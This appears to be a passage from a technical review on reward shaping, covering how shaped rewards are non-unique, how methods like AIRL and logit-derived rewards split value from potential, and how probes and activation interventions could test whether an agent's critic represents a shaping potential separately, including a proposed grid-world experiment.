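Jenner and colleagues give a rule for choosing one reward from all those that differ only by shaping. The researcher first assigns a positive weight to every possible move. A reward is "divergence-free" if, at every state, the weighted rewards for moves out of the state add up to γ times the weighted rewards for moves into it. Jenner and colleagues prove that every reward is the sum of exactly one divergence-free reward and a shaping term. The rule picks this divergence-free reward, which also has the lowest weighted sum of squares of all the rewards that differ from it only by shaping. They compare the rule to gauge fixing,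 in which physicists pick one of many equivalent descriptions of a system for convenience. Researchers can use the rule to measure how far apart two rewards are while ignoring any shaping.

The rule gives a unique answer, but it may not be the designer's reward. In the corridor, if the agent can only step forward from A, there are seven possible moves. If all seven have the same weight and the potential is fixed at zero at the goal, the smallest reward is between −0.12 and −0.07 for every move except the last. For the last move it is about 0.055, compared with the designer's reward of 1.

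The answer also depends on the weights. If each move were weighted by how often a trained agent makes it, steps back would have almost no weight, and the smallest reward would approach the one that only penalizes wrong moves.

Economists use a different rule, which Kang (2026) explains in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. They assume that in every state one action, the anchor, has a known reward. In a well-known model of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, because the modeller specifies the cost of a new engine in advance. The anchor's reward, the policy, the environment's dynamics and the discount factor together determine every other reward.

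In the corridor, if we assume that stepping back earns 0 and that stepping forward in A also earns 0, only the designer's reward fits. If we instead assume that stepping forward always earns 0, only the penalty for wrong moves fits. An anchor like these identifies the right reward when the researcher already knows part of that reward.

### Learning the split with two heads

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to learn the split from demonstrations. Their method, AIRL, trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's moves from those of a learning agent, while the agent trains to fool the classifier. The classifier gives each move the score

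f(s, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s),

where g is the reward head and h is the shaping head. It then compares this score with the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to the action.

Once the agent imitates the expert perfectly, the classifier can do no better than chance, and the score must equal the logarithm of the expert's probability for the action. For a soft-optimal expert, this logarithm is the advantage. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward r depends only on the state, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s). Matching this with the score gives g = r and h = V, each up to a constant.

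Fu and colleagues tested the method on small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, in which any action from one state earned a reward of 1. When the reward head took only the state as input, it recovered the true reward. When it also took the action, it learned a shaped advantage function instead. They then changed the environment's dynamics and trained new agents on each learned reward. Agents trained on the state-only reward behaved optimally, while those trained on the other reward did only slightly better than random.

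A harder task was to learn a reward from a simulated four-legged robot and use it to train one with two disabled legs. Training with the state-only reward produced an average score of 130, compared with 316 for training with the true reward and −59 for copying the original robot's policy directly.

AIRL's shaping head does not recover the designer's potential. If the expert had trained on a shaped reward, it would behave the same way, because shaping leaves advantages unchanged. The heads would then converge to r and V again, and the designer's Φ would appear in neither.

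Even the recovery of r requires several conditions, and Kang shows that the ambiguity can return if any of them fails.

- The true reward and both heads must depend only on the state. If the reward head can see the action, every possible h has a matching g.
- The environment must be deterministic. AIRL's score uses the one next state that occurred, but an advantage averages over all the next states that could have occurred.
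- The states must be connected in a particular way. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one move, and a chain of links must join every state to every other.
- Training must reach the exact point at which the classifier cannot tell the expert from the agent.

The corridor fails the first condition because a step forward from D earns 1 and a step back earns 0. It also fails the third if the agent can only step forward from A. Each move then takes the agent from A or C to B or D, or the reverse, until it reaches the goal, so no chain of links joins the two groups. A reward of 1 in B and D and −0.9 in A and C then depends only on the state, but it is also purely a shaping term, with a potential of −1 in B and D and 0 elsewhere. AIRL could add any multiple of it to the recovered reward. Cao and colleagues describe the same problem for environments that cycle through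 fixed groups of states.

In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that linking all the states does not guarantee a unique split. In their example, two of three states are dead ends, and the third leads to each of the three with probability one third. All three are linked, but a potential that differs between the dead ends still satisfies their equations as γ approaches 1, as long as its value in the third state is the average of the other two. They propose a condition on the rank of the transition matrix instead. However, their equations average over the agent's actions, so the objection holds only if the next state is random. If the agent's action determined the next state, each action would give its own equation, and Fu and colleagues' argument would hold.

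### What happens when the environment changes

Changing the environment can expose some hidden shaping terms but not others. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with three states, S, A and B, and no discounting. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, both with reward 0. Returning to S gives a reward of 1 from A and −1 from B. The best policy is to alternate between S and A.

If we shape this reward with a potential of 0 in S, 1 in A and −1 in B, the agent gets 1 for moving to A, −1 for moving to B and 0 for either return trip. We can record the result with a formula that computes the shaping term from the state the agent actually reaches, or with a table that lists a reward for each state and action, such as 1 for action a in S. Both give the same rewards in this environment.

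Suppose the actions then swap effects, so that a leads to B. The formula now subtracts 1 for action a, since a leads to the state with the lower potential, and the best policy is still to visit A. The table still lists 1 for action a. An agent that trains on the table keeps visiting B and gets 1 less of the original reward on each visit.

Ng and colleagues' theorem holds for any dynamics, so the formula still preserves the optimal policies when the dynamics change. The table contains a shaping term for the old dynamics, which no longer cancels under the new ones. Computing a reward from a critic produces this kind of table, which limits how a researcher can use that reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the dynamics change for every state and action, a reward that fits the old action values perfectly could make any policy look optimal.

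Changing the environment can also help narrow the choice of reward. Suppose two soft-optimal agents have the same reward but different dynamics or discount factors. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two settings differ enough, at most one reward fits both agents, up to a constant. The settings differ enough when a certain set of linear equations, one for each state-action pair, has no solution in which both agents' value functions shift by more than a constant. There are usually more equations than unknowns, so two settings are often sufficient.

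This result assumes that the reward is one fixed table indexed by state and action. Adding a potential to the table would require different entries under each set of dynamics, so only the unshaped table fits both agents. If the reward can also depend on the next state, R + F_Ψ fits the behaviour in every environment with the same discount factor, and testing more such environments cannot distinguish it from R.

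Changing the discount factor could still separate them. If the agent discounts by δ, a shaping term built for γ leaves an extra reward of (γ − δ)Ψ(s') on each move. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.99, that is −0.09 times the potential of the next state, which can change the agent's behaviour. But if all the agents had trained on the same fixed R', comparing them would identify R', not the designer's R.

### Rewards read from token probabilities

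Rewards read out of language models have the same ambiguity. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) interprets a model's logits, the raw scores it converts into token probabilities, as action values. Under mild assumptions, each set of action values corresponds to exactly one reward.

However, the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 2 and 0 for two tokens give the same probabilities as logits of 5 and 3. If we add a number c(s) to every logit that follows the text s, the probabilities stay the same, but the reward we infer changes by c(s) − c(s'). This change is a shaping term with potential −c and no discounting, so token probabilities determine the reward only up to a shaping term.

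Rafailov and colleagues apply this to direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They compare the trained model's probability for each token with that of the model before training. Apart from a scaling factor, the logarithm of the ratio equals

r(s, a) + V(s') − V(s),

which is a reward with the value function as its potential, just as in AIRL. Training compares only answers to the same prompt, so the value of the prompt cancels.

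*Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives a similar identity for models that learn by imitating example answers, then removes V to reduce noise and a bias related to answer length. *LC-ERD* (2026) argues that the reward in a model's logits is unique after all, because it has minimal norm. But minimal norm is a rule for choosing among rewards that fit equally well. In the corridor, a rule of that kind led to a small penalty for almost every move.

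### What this means for a probe

To train a probe, a researcher has to label each state with the number the probe should predict. For a shaped agent, the obvious labels are the designer's V and Φ, but labels from any other split are equally consistent with the reward the agent received. On square B of the corridor, a researcher could train a probe for "the potential" to predict 0.2, 0 or −0.61.

A linear probe, whose prediction is a weighted sum of the activations, cannot distinguish between some of these splits. If one linear probe can read V and another can read Φ, then others can read V − Φ/2 and Φ/2 just as exactly, and those are the base value and potential of a different split. A probe that reads Φ would therefore show that the designer's potential is readable from the network, but only the designer's training code would justify calling it *the* potential, unless the network's internal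 structure favoured that split over the others.

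## What would show that a network represents the potential separately?

The strongest evidence would come from an intervention. If a critic computes V and Φ separately and subtracts Φ from V, then raising its internal Φ should lower its output by the same amount and leave its internal V unchanged. A probe that predicts Φ accurately is much weaker evidence, because it can succeed on a network that never computes Φ. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that researchers need to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

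### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

A potential is usually a simple function of what the agent observes. If the observation includes the positions of the agent and the goal, a network may compute the distance between them for reasons unrelated to shaping. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports linear directions that steer four task-level distances and three other quantities in the activations of OpenVLA-OFT, a robot-control model that learned by imitating demonstrations, not from reward. Finding a similar direction in a shaped agent would therefore not show that shaping had produced it.

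Potentials also tend to correlate with the base value, since designers choose them to measure progress. In the four-square corridor, the correlation between Φ and V is 0.999, so a probe trained to predict Φ there could score almost perfectly from V alone.

Even if Φ and V were unrelated, a linear probe could also read Φ without showing that the network represents it separately. A critic's output is normally a weighted sum of the activations in its last hidden layer, so a linear probe can always read V' from that layer. If a second linear probe can read V from the same layer, subtracting the first probe's weights from the second's gives a probe that reads V − V', which is Φ. The second probe is realistic because value is often easy to read from a network's activations. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), for instance, a linear probe that received a small language model's hidden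 states and some measures of its uncertainty estimated value with a correlation of 0.83.

This relation is exact for probes fitted by ordinary least squares. If the matrix A holds the activations and the vector y holds the labels, the fitted weights are (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀy. The labels for Φ are the labels for V minus the labels for V', so the weights of the Φ probe are the weights of the V probe minus those of the V' probe, whatever the network does with these quantities. Training the Φ probe therefore adds no information to the other two.

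The last hidden layer is also a poor place to look because the critic's single output depends on only one weighted sum of its units. If the layer has 128 units, changes in the other 127 dimensions don't affect the output. Any information in this layer that distinguishes V from V' therefore has no effect on the output. If the critic does use V and Φ separately, it must do so in earlier layers.

How the researcher fits the probe also matters. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that least-squares probes tend to rely on directions that the network doesn't use. After a change of coordinates that makes the directions uncorrelated, the weight on each direction is

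cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the direction's covariance with the label, σ² is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares sets λ to zero. A direction that hardly varies then gets a huge weight if it has even a slight covariance with the label. Ridge regression uses a positive λ, which keeps such weights small.

Emneby and colleagues tested both kinds of probe on a small transformer that predicts symbols from a random process with three hidden states. They used the probes to estimate the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. The least-squares probe's squared error was about a fortieth of the ridge probe's, but edits along its directions had almost no effect on the network's predictions. Edits along the ridge probe's directions mostly changed the predictions as they should. A single direction with a variance of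 about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. Testing on new sequences did not expose the problem in this network, because the least-squares probe was still more accurate than the ridge probe.

### Controls for the probe

A researcher can rule out some of these explanations by training the same kind of probe on three other sources and comparing accuracy. A probe on the raw observation shows how much of Φ is available before the network processes it. A probe on an untrained network with the same architecture shows how much comes from passing the observation through random layers, which can make some quantities easier to decode. A probe on the unshaped twin shows how much comes from learning the task. For a distance potential, the twin is the most important comparison, because any agent that has learned to reach a goal may represent distance. All the probes should use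 the same set of states, since shaping can change which states an agent visits and how often.

A better control is to use random numbers as the potential Φ, one for each cell of a grid. The best policy stays the same, as it does for any potential, but nothing about the task would lead an unshaped agent to compute this pattern. If the pattern is easier to read from the shaped agent than from its unshaped twin, shaping is the likely cause.

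The probe may also memorize the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that read parts of speech from the language model ELMo. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the probes to predict it. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy on the real task was little evidence of what ELMo represents. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity.

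*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that a network may still have the information needed to predict random labels. If a layer identifies each word, a probe can look up any label assigned to it, random or not. Likewise, if a layer identifies the agent's cell in a grid, a linear probe can read any pattern of numbers assigned to the cells. A natural control for an arbitrary potential is to train probes on the pattern used to train the agent and on a hundred fresh random patterns. All the patterns are equally arbitrary, so if the probe reads the agent's training pattern clearly better than the fresh ones, it isn't just looking up cells.

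*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a finer version of the control task, since its probes might succeed just by detecting how far along a chain of reasoning a state comes from. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. In a grid where the potential changes between episodes, a researcher could shuffle the values of Φ among episodes in which the agent stands on the same cell. A probe that did equally well on the shuffled labels would be detecting the cell rather than the potential.

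### A current instrument: hidden automata

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) combines several of these checks. Each task uses an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a few states as it receives symbols. The agent chooses some of the symbols, and the environment draws the rest at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and it gets a reward of 1 if the automaton finishes in an accepting state. In the parity task, the agent succeeds if the sequence contains an even number of 1s. Because Allchin knows the automaton, he can calculate the best possible success rate and the true state at every step.

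He takes four measurements.

- The agent's success rate, divided by the best possible rate. Random play scores 0.67 on parity.
- The accuracy of a linear probe for the state, compared with always guessing the most common state. Allchin scales this so that 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, and adds a control task.
- The capacity of the architecture, which he finds by training the same kind of network directly on the true states. If this network succeeds and the agent's probe fails, the architecture was not the obstacle.
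- The effect of editing the activations along the direction that the probe found. The agent's preferred action should change as the automaton's rules predict, and more often than after an equally large edit in a random direction.

The effects of the edits could not have been predicted from the probe's results. In seven agents that Allchin had also trained to predict the state, edits produced the predicted action in 32% to 68% of cases, versus 0% to 21% for edits in random directions. He then tested five agents trained on reward alone, on a task where the probe could read the state well. The rate ranged from 4% to 47%, versus 4% to 7% for random directions, and in two of the five agents the edits worked no better than random ones. These five agents differed only in their random seeds, so the same training can produce one network that uses a readable quantity and another that does not.

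The results also depended on which states the probes were tested on. Testing on the agents' own behaviour had made the states look easier to decode. When Allchin tested the probes on random play instead, ten more of his 153 randomly generated automata fell below his threshold for having learned the state.

One of Allchin's experiments used potential-based shaping, with the best achievable success rate from each state as Φ. On parity, the probe for the state was then 0.30 more accurate than guessing, about as good as when he trained the network to predict the state directly. He did not probe for Φ, which would be difficult to find here because it is the optimal value function apart from discounting, so the ideal critic would output roughly zero everywhere. The same methods would also apply to a better-chosen potential. The probe would predict Φ instead of the state, the capacity test would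 train a network to output V and Φ separately, and the edits would test for a change in value instead of action.

### What an intervention should show

Suppose linear probes with weights w_V and w_Φ read V and Φ from a hidden layer. The researcher adds a vector u to the activations, with w_Φ · u = δ and w_V · u = 0. This raises the probes' estimate of Φ by δ and leaves their estimate of V unchanged. If the network computes V − Φ from these two quantities, three things should follow.

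- The critic's output falls by δ.
- Probes for V in later layers give the same reading as before.
- In a Q-network, which outputs one value for each action, every value falls by δ and the preferred action stays the same.

On square B of the corridor, for example, V is 0.81, Φ is 0.2 and the critic outputs 0.61. Raising the internal Φ by 0.1 should lower the output to 0.51, while V still reads 0.81. A Q-network gives 0.61 for stepping forward and 0.456 for stepping back. The same change should lower these to 0.51 and 0.356, so the agent still steps forward. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) derives the same relation for potentials that depend on the whole interaction history.

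The equal fall in all action values is necessary but not very specific, because lowering the internal V by δ without changing the advantages would have the same effect on a Q-network's outputs. The V readings in later layers distinguish the two cases.

In the last hidden layer, the first prediction holds whatever the network represents. The critic's output weights there form a perfect V' probe, and with least-squares probes they equal w_V − w_Φ. Adding u therefore changes the output by w_V · u − w_Φ · u = −δ. The test is informative only in earlier layers, where the choice of u does not guarantee the result.

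Emneby and colleagues define a general version of this test, which they call intervention faithfulness. The researcher shifts a quantity inside the network, calculates what the output should now be, and measures the difference between that and the actual output. They recommend trying several ridge penalties and choosing the one with the smallest difference. In the language model Llama-2-7B, they used this method to find a direction for people's birth years, then replaced one person's value along it with another's. The chosen ridge probe cut the error by about half, while a least-squares probe did no better than leaving the network alone. Because the penalty is chosen by its result on this test, a researcher should choose it on one set of states and report results on another.

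A second test is to edit the world instead of the activations. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) does this in Crafter, a survival game in which an agent needs an iron pickaxe to collect diamonds. If a frozen critic has learned only that diamonds are associated with reward, adding a diamond should raise its value estimate even when the agent has no pickaxe. If it has learned that the pickaxe is required, the estimate should hardly change. For a potential based on straight-line distance, a researcher could block the agent's route with a wall. This lowers V without changing Φ, so a reading of Φ that also changed would be suspect.

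### How interventions can mislead

Researchers often test whether a network needs some information by deleting the direction that a probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this usually doesn't remove the information. Suppose a network stores a number y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. After deletion the activations are (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second copy. In a small transformer that tracks how deeply brackets are nested, deleting the probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy by nearly a third, yet a refitted probe was as accurate as before. In other models the deletion barely reduced accuracy, and the information was still there.

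Jiang's remedy is to fit a probe, delete its direction and repeat until new probes do no better than chance, then compare the model's loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. Two pretrained models that kept track of whether a count was odd or even lost 71% and 89% of their above-chance accuracy. The first figure is an average over four training runs, with a standard deviation of 35 points. Deleting random directions removed less than 3%. The method removes only information that linear probes can read.

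An edit can also produce exactly the right output for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a tiny network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but always zero.

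Patching means replacing part of the activations from one input with the corresponding part from another. For example, the inputs 1 and 3 give the activations (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). Patching from the second into the first along the direction (1, 1, 0) raises the average of the first two units from 0.5 to 1.5, so both units rise by 1 and the activations become (2, 1, 1). The output is now 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as for the input 3. This happens because the disconnected first unit differs between the two inputs, and patching along this direction uses that difference to activate the dormant second unit. The result could be mistaken for evidence that the network stores its input along this direction.

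Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on sentences where the model must work out which of two people received something. Patching along one direction in a middle layer removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, although patching the whole layer had no such effect. When they dropped the part of the direction that later weights map to zero, the patch removed only 13.5%. A direction in the model's main stream of activations kept most of its effect under the same check, going from 140.7% to 127.5%. A direction proposed for Φ should pass this check too.

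More than one explanation may pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list the possible explanations, and they found 85 subnetworks that could each do the task alone, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They also swapped internal values to test whether two different algorithms matched the network, and found 159 matches with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm. Larger networks had more explanations, while networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer.

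To test whether a network follows some algorithm, such as "compute V, compute Φ, subtract", a researcher needs a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, every algorithm that solves the task fits every network that solves it. The proof mainly assumes that each layer preserves all the information in the input and can produce every possible output. In their experiments, complicated maps achieved perfect scores on language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

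The proof shows that a map exists, but not that a researcher could learn that map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Linear maps did not fit the random language models, and approached a perfect fit only in a fully trained model. So a test for Φ should use linear maps, repeat every intervention on an untrained network, and score the results on new inputs. This test would miss a potential that the network stores nonlinearly.

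Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful without being unique, if it predicts and controls what the network does. By that standard, a researcher could say that treating a critic as V − Φ predicts how it responds to edits, but would need more evidence to say that the critic works only this way. Like probes, interventions have difficulty distinguishing the designer's split from others. Raising Φ by δ while leaving V unchanged lowers the output by δ, but so does raising Φ/2 by δ while leaving V − Φ/2 unchanged.

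### A proposed experiment

The following design is a proposal and has no results yet. Its numbers are starting points.

An agent moves on a nine-by-nine grid to a goal placed in one of ten cells each episode. A wall fills the middle row except for one gap at the left or right end. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and is the only way to end the episode. The agent sees its own cell, the goal, the gap and one of ten symbols. With no goals in the middle row, there are 72 possible starting cells, 10 goals, 2 gaps and 10 symbols, which makes 14,400 inputs. The researcher can test the network on all of them, so differences in where agents go don't matter.

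Each of the ten symbols has its own potential Φ, a random pattern of numbers over the grid that is zero at the goal. The researcher adjusts the patterns so that the numbers in each pattern sum to zero, the ten numbers for each cell sum to zero, and Φ varies about as much as V. Φ is then uncorrelated with the optimal base value. A linear probe on the raw observation can predict almost none of Φ, because Φ depends on the combination of cell and symbol.

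Each training arm includes both an actor-critic agent, whose actor and critic share no layers, and a Q-network. The reward is not rescaled.

1. Unshaped twins, for which the symbol means nothing.
2. Agents with a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal.
3. Agents with one random pattern that stays the same in every episode.
4. Agents with all ten patterns, where the symbol shows which one is in use. Training covers 80 of the 100 pairs of goal and pattern, and the other 20 are for testing.
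5. Agents trained like those in arm 4, but with symbols that are unrelated to the pattern.
6. Agents trained like those in arm 4, but with separate outputs for the base reward and the shaping term, each trained on its own part of the reward. The tests should find V and Φ here, since the designer has built them in.

The experiment would use twenty seeds per arm, with the same initial weights across arms where the architecture allows it. Five would probably be too few, given how much Allchin's five agents differed. In the worst of Jiang's cases, the standard deviation across seeds was about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that level, the difference between two arms would have a standard error of about 0.25 with five seeds and 0.13 with twenty. With twenty, the experiment would take 240 small networks in total.

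The researcher first checks that the critic's output is close to V − Φ, with V calculated exactly for the agent's own policy. The researcher then uses ridge probes to look for V and Φ in every hidden layer, and runs the controls described above. The interventions are in the first two of the three hidden layers.

- Raise Φ by various amounts within its normal range. The output should fall by the same amounts, and the V reading in the third layer should stay put.
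- Swap the part of the activations that carries Φ between two inputs. Suppose V is 0.8 and Φ is 0.2 for the first input, and V is 0.5 and Φ is 0.1 for the second. After a swap into the first, a critic that keeps the two quantities apart should output 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If the researcher has really found V', the output will be that of the second input, 0.4.
- Delete directions until no linear probe can read Φ. A critic that keeps V and Φ apart should then output roughly V, since Φ averages zero. A critic that carries only V' would lose both.

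The researcher should set the pass criteria in advance, as Allchin did for one of his comparisons. A reasonable rule would be that, in at least 15 of 20 seeds, the output changes by 80% to 120% of the predicted amount and the V reading changes by less than 20% of that amount.

The table shows how to read the results from arm 4.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The tests also fail in arm 6 | The method can't detect separate quantities, so the other results are uninformative |
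| Φ is no easier to read than in the twin or an untrained network | There is no sign that shaping left a separate Φ |
| Φ is easier to read than in any control, but edits don't change the output | The network contains information about Φ that its critic doesn't use in this form |
| Edits change the output, but swaps also bring in the other input's V | The probe found V', or some other mixture |
| All three interventions succeed, and the critic is accurate on the 20 new pairs | The critic represents V and Φ separately |
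| The critic is accurate on the new pairs, but the interventions fail | The critic may keep them apart in a nonlinear form |

Arm 4 varies the goal and the potential independently, which rewards separating the two quantities, so success there would not show that ordinary shaped agents separate them. Arms 2 and 3 are closer to normal practice but would give weaker evidence. In arm 2, the researcher can move the gap in the wall, which changes V but not the straight-line distance. In arm 3, the fixed pattern depends only on the cell, so the main comparison is with fresh random patterns. If the interventions succeed in arm 4 but fail in arms 2 and 3, critics probably learn V' directly unless the task rewards separation.

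Arm 5 checks for errors in the code. Its critic receives no information about which pattern is in use, so a probe should not be able to read the pattern from it.

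## What have studies found about reward and value inside trained systems?

No published study appears to have trained an agent on potential-shaped reward and then searched its network for the potential. The closest experiments used probes to look for related quantities, such as value, distance to the goal or progress through a task. The probes often found these quantities, even in networks trained without shaped reward, but editing the directions they identified usually had little effect.

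### The closest experiments

The closest study is Allchin's, which included a shaped version of his hidden-automaton tasks and probed agents for the state that determines the potential. On parity, the probe beat guessing by 0.30 with shaping, compared with 0.13 or 0.20 for his unshaped PPO agents, depending on how training assigned credit to earlier actions. On a second task, where the symbols must form a binary number divisible by three, the figures were 0.35 with shaping and 0.21 or 0.34 without.

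On parity, shaped agents carried more information about the variable that determines Φ. But an agent also needs that variable to choose its next symbol, so any agent that learns the task well might carry it. On the second task, Allchin gave a weaker algorithm five times as much training without shaping, and its probe score rose from 0.02 to 0.34. Shaping may likewise have raised the score on parity only by helping the agents learn the task.

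*VRAIL* (2025) describes a method that learns a potential as a model separate from the agent. In the linear version, the potential is readable because each state feature has one weight, which shows how much the feature matters. With this potential fixed, an ordinary deep Q-network learned the task in all five training runs, compared with four of five without the potential. The readable weights belong to the model that computes the shaping rewards, and the Q-network may not contain anything like them.

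*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) starts from a shaped reward function and looks for a simpler equivalent. In one grid, the original reward was 1 on a single square and 0 elsewhere. The method recovered something close to it after shaping with the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, or random numbers. It succeeded partly because it favors sparse rewards and the original was sparse. In the corridor with four squares, a rule that minimizes the sum of the rewards' absolute values would choose the penalties for wrong moves, which total 0.515 over the seven moves, instead of the designer's reward, which totals 1.

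### Progress and distance without shaping

For tasks with a goal, Müller and Kudenko describe the potential as a measure of how close a state is to the goal. Robot-control models trained without shaping can be used to test whether a network represents such a quantity. One of them, π0.5, is built on PaliGemma, a model trained on images and text, and learns to predict the actions in human demonstrations.

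In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of π0.5, a robot control model, during 300 successful runs of six simulated tasks. They labelled each moment with the fraction of the run remaining and trained a linear probe to predict it. On new successful runs, the probe explained 83% of the variance in the labels. A probe on PaliGemma, the model π0.5 was built on, explained 69%, although PaliGemma had never been trained to predict robot actions. Progress could therefore be decoded from a model trained without shaped reward, and fairly well even before the model had learned to act. To attribute a progress signal in a robot to progress-based shaping, researchers would need to compare it with the same model trained without shaping.

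It is also unclear to what extent these probes track progress on the task the robot was given. In an earlier study of π0.5, *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the first layer of the model's language component. The probe explained 95% of the variance in remaining time, and a control with shuffled labels indicated that it was not just memorizing. But its output hardly changed when they replaced an instruction to put a pear on a plate with one to put an apple there. The probe seems to have tracked how far along the scene looked regardless of which fruit the robot was supposed to move, whereas a potential for moving the pear would have to depend on the pear.

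They then trained a second probe on a deeper layer and included mismatched instructions, labelled as no progress. This probe responded to the instruction, but it explained only 33% of the variance under the original instructions. This was partly because of the labels, since nobody knows how much progress a robot reaching for a pear has made towards moving an apple.

The readings track more than elapsed time. When a robot gets stuck, the probe's estimate of the remaining work stops falling on schedule, and the later study used this deviation to detect failures. Such a detector can be measured by how often it gives a failed run a higher warning score than a successful one. Guessing would score 50%, and the progress probe scored 91% in simulation. On a real robot arm, where the task was to tell failed moments from successful ones, its score ranged from 92% for moving an open bag of candy to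 26% for pouring coffee beans. Spilled beans take up a small part of the image, so the activations may not change enough to reveal the failure.

Language models can also contain a distance-like quantity that they were not trained to produce for the task. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three general-purpose models a navigation task on a five-by-five grid. The models could see only neighboring squares but kept a record of the squares they had seen. Luo and colleagues defined the value of a move as minus the length of the shortest known path from the next square to the goal, which is a standard distance potential evaluated at the next square. A linear probe on the activations just before the model answered picked the best move in 98% to nearly 100% of the states tested. It also worked well where the route required a detour and the simple grid distance favored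 the wrong move.

The same kind of information looked much coarser in a later test of GPT-OSS-20B, one of Luo and colleagues' three models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on fully visible grids from 7 to 15 squares wide. Probes estimated the number of steps to the goal with an average error of about three steps and explained only 36% to 47% of the variance. The larger grids may account for some of the difference. The tasks also differed, since ranking moves only requires knowing which neighboring square is closer, while estimating distance requires the length of the whole route. Finding a potential Φ is more like estimating distance, because shaping adds and subtracts the values of Φ, so a probe has to recover those values and not just their order.

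None of these distance readings distinguishes the potential from the base value. When the only reward is for reaching the goal, as in the corridor, the best possible value also depends only on distance. A network that tracks distance could use it to compute both V and a distance-based Φ, but it may compute neither.

Arghal and colleagues also found behaviour that someone might mistake for a trace of shaping. In some mazes they placed a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. A potential that was high near the key would not give a well-trained agent a reason to make this detour, since the shaping rewards would cancel out. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games.

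### What small game-playing agents contain

The robot and language models above were not trained on a known reward for these tasks, so it is hard to say what their values should be. Small agents trained by reinforcement learning avoid this problem. In a 2024 progress report on the forum LessWrong, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for value in agents that had learned Pong by playing against each other. They mainly studied an agent with separate actor and critic networks.

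They first searched without telling the probe what value was. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a position worth 0.4 to one player is worth −0.4 to the other. They showed the network each moment from both players' sides, s and s', and trained a probe f to minimise

(f(s) + f(s'))² + α[(1 − |f(s)|)² + (1 − |f(s')|)²].

The first term pushes the two outputs to be opposites. The second, weighted by α, pushes them towards 1 or −1, because without it the probe could minimize the loss by always outputting zero.

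In the critic's late layers, the probe found a direction that resembled value. In the actor, the probe instead picked up which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching, since these features also reverse when the players swap views. Dumas and colleagues could read value from the actor only by training a probe on the critic's outputs. They did not measure how accurate any of the probes were, and the critic rated most positions as about even until the ball had passed a player. The result is therefore only weak evidence for the specialization of actors and critics described earlier.

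This unlabelled search could not isolate a potential. Suppose a designer shaped the agents with a potential that was positive when the ball was in the opponent's half and negative when it was in the agent's own half. V, Φ and V − Φ would all reverse sign between the players, so all three would fit the first term equally well. The second term would favor whichever was most often close to 1 or −1, regardless of its role in the reward.

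In 2023, Mini and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes, with the cheese always near the top right corner during training. They found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese's location, and they could partly redirect the agent to other squares by editing these channels. This was early evidence that a researcher can find and change a goal-related quantity in a trained policy. But both V and a distance potential depend on the goal's location, so editing that location should change both together. The edit therefore wouldn't reveal whether the network represents them separately.

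In a later experiment with weaker results, researchers trained a transformer agent with about 5 million parameters for a billion steps in Craftax, a survival game with a long list of achievements. Linear probes on the agent's activations could predict which of several goals it might be pursuing, but probes on the raw observation did just as well. Adding the probe directions to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

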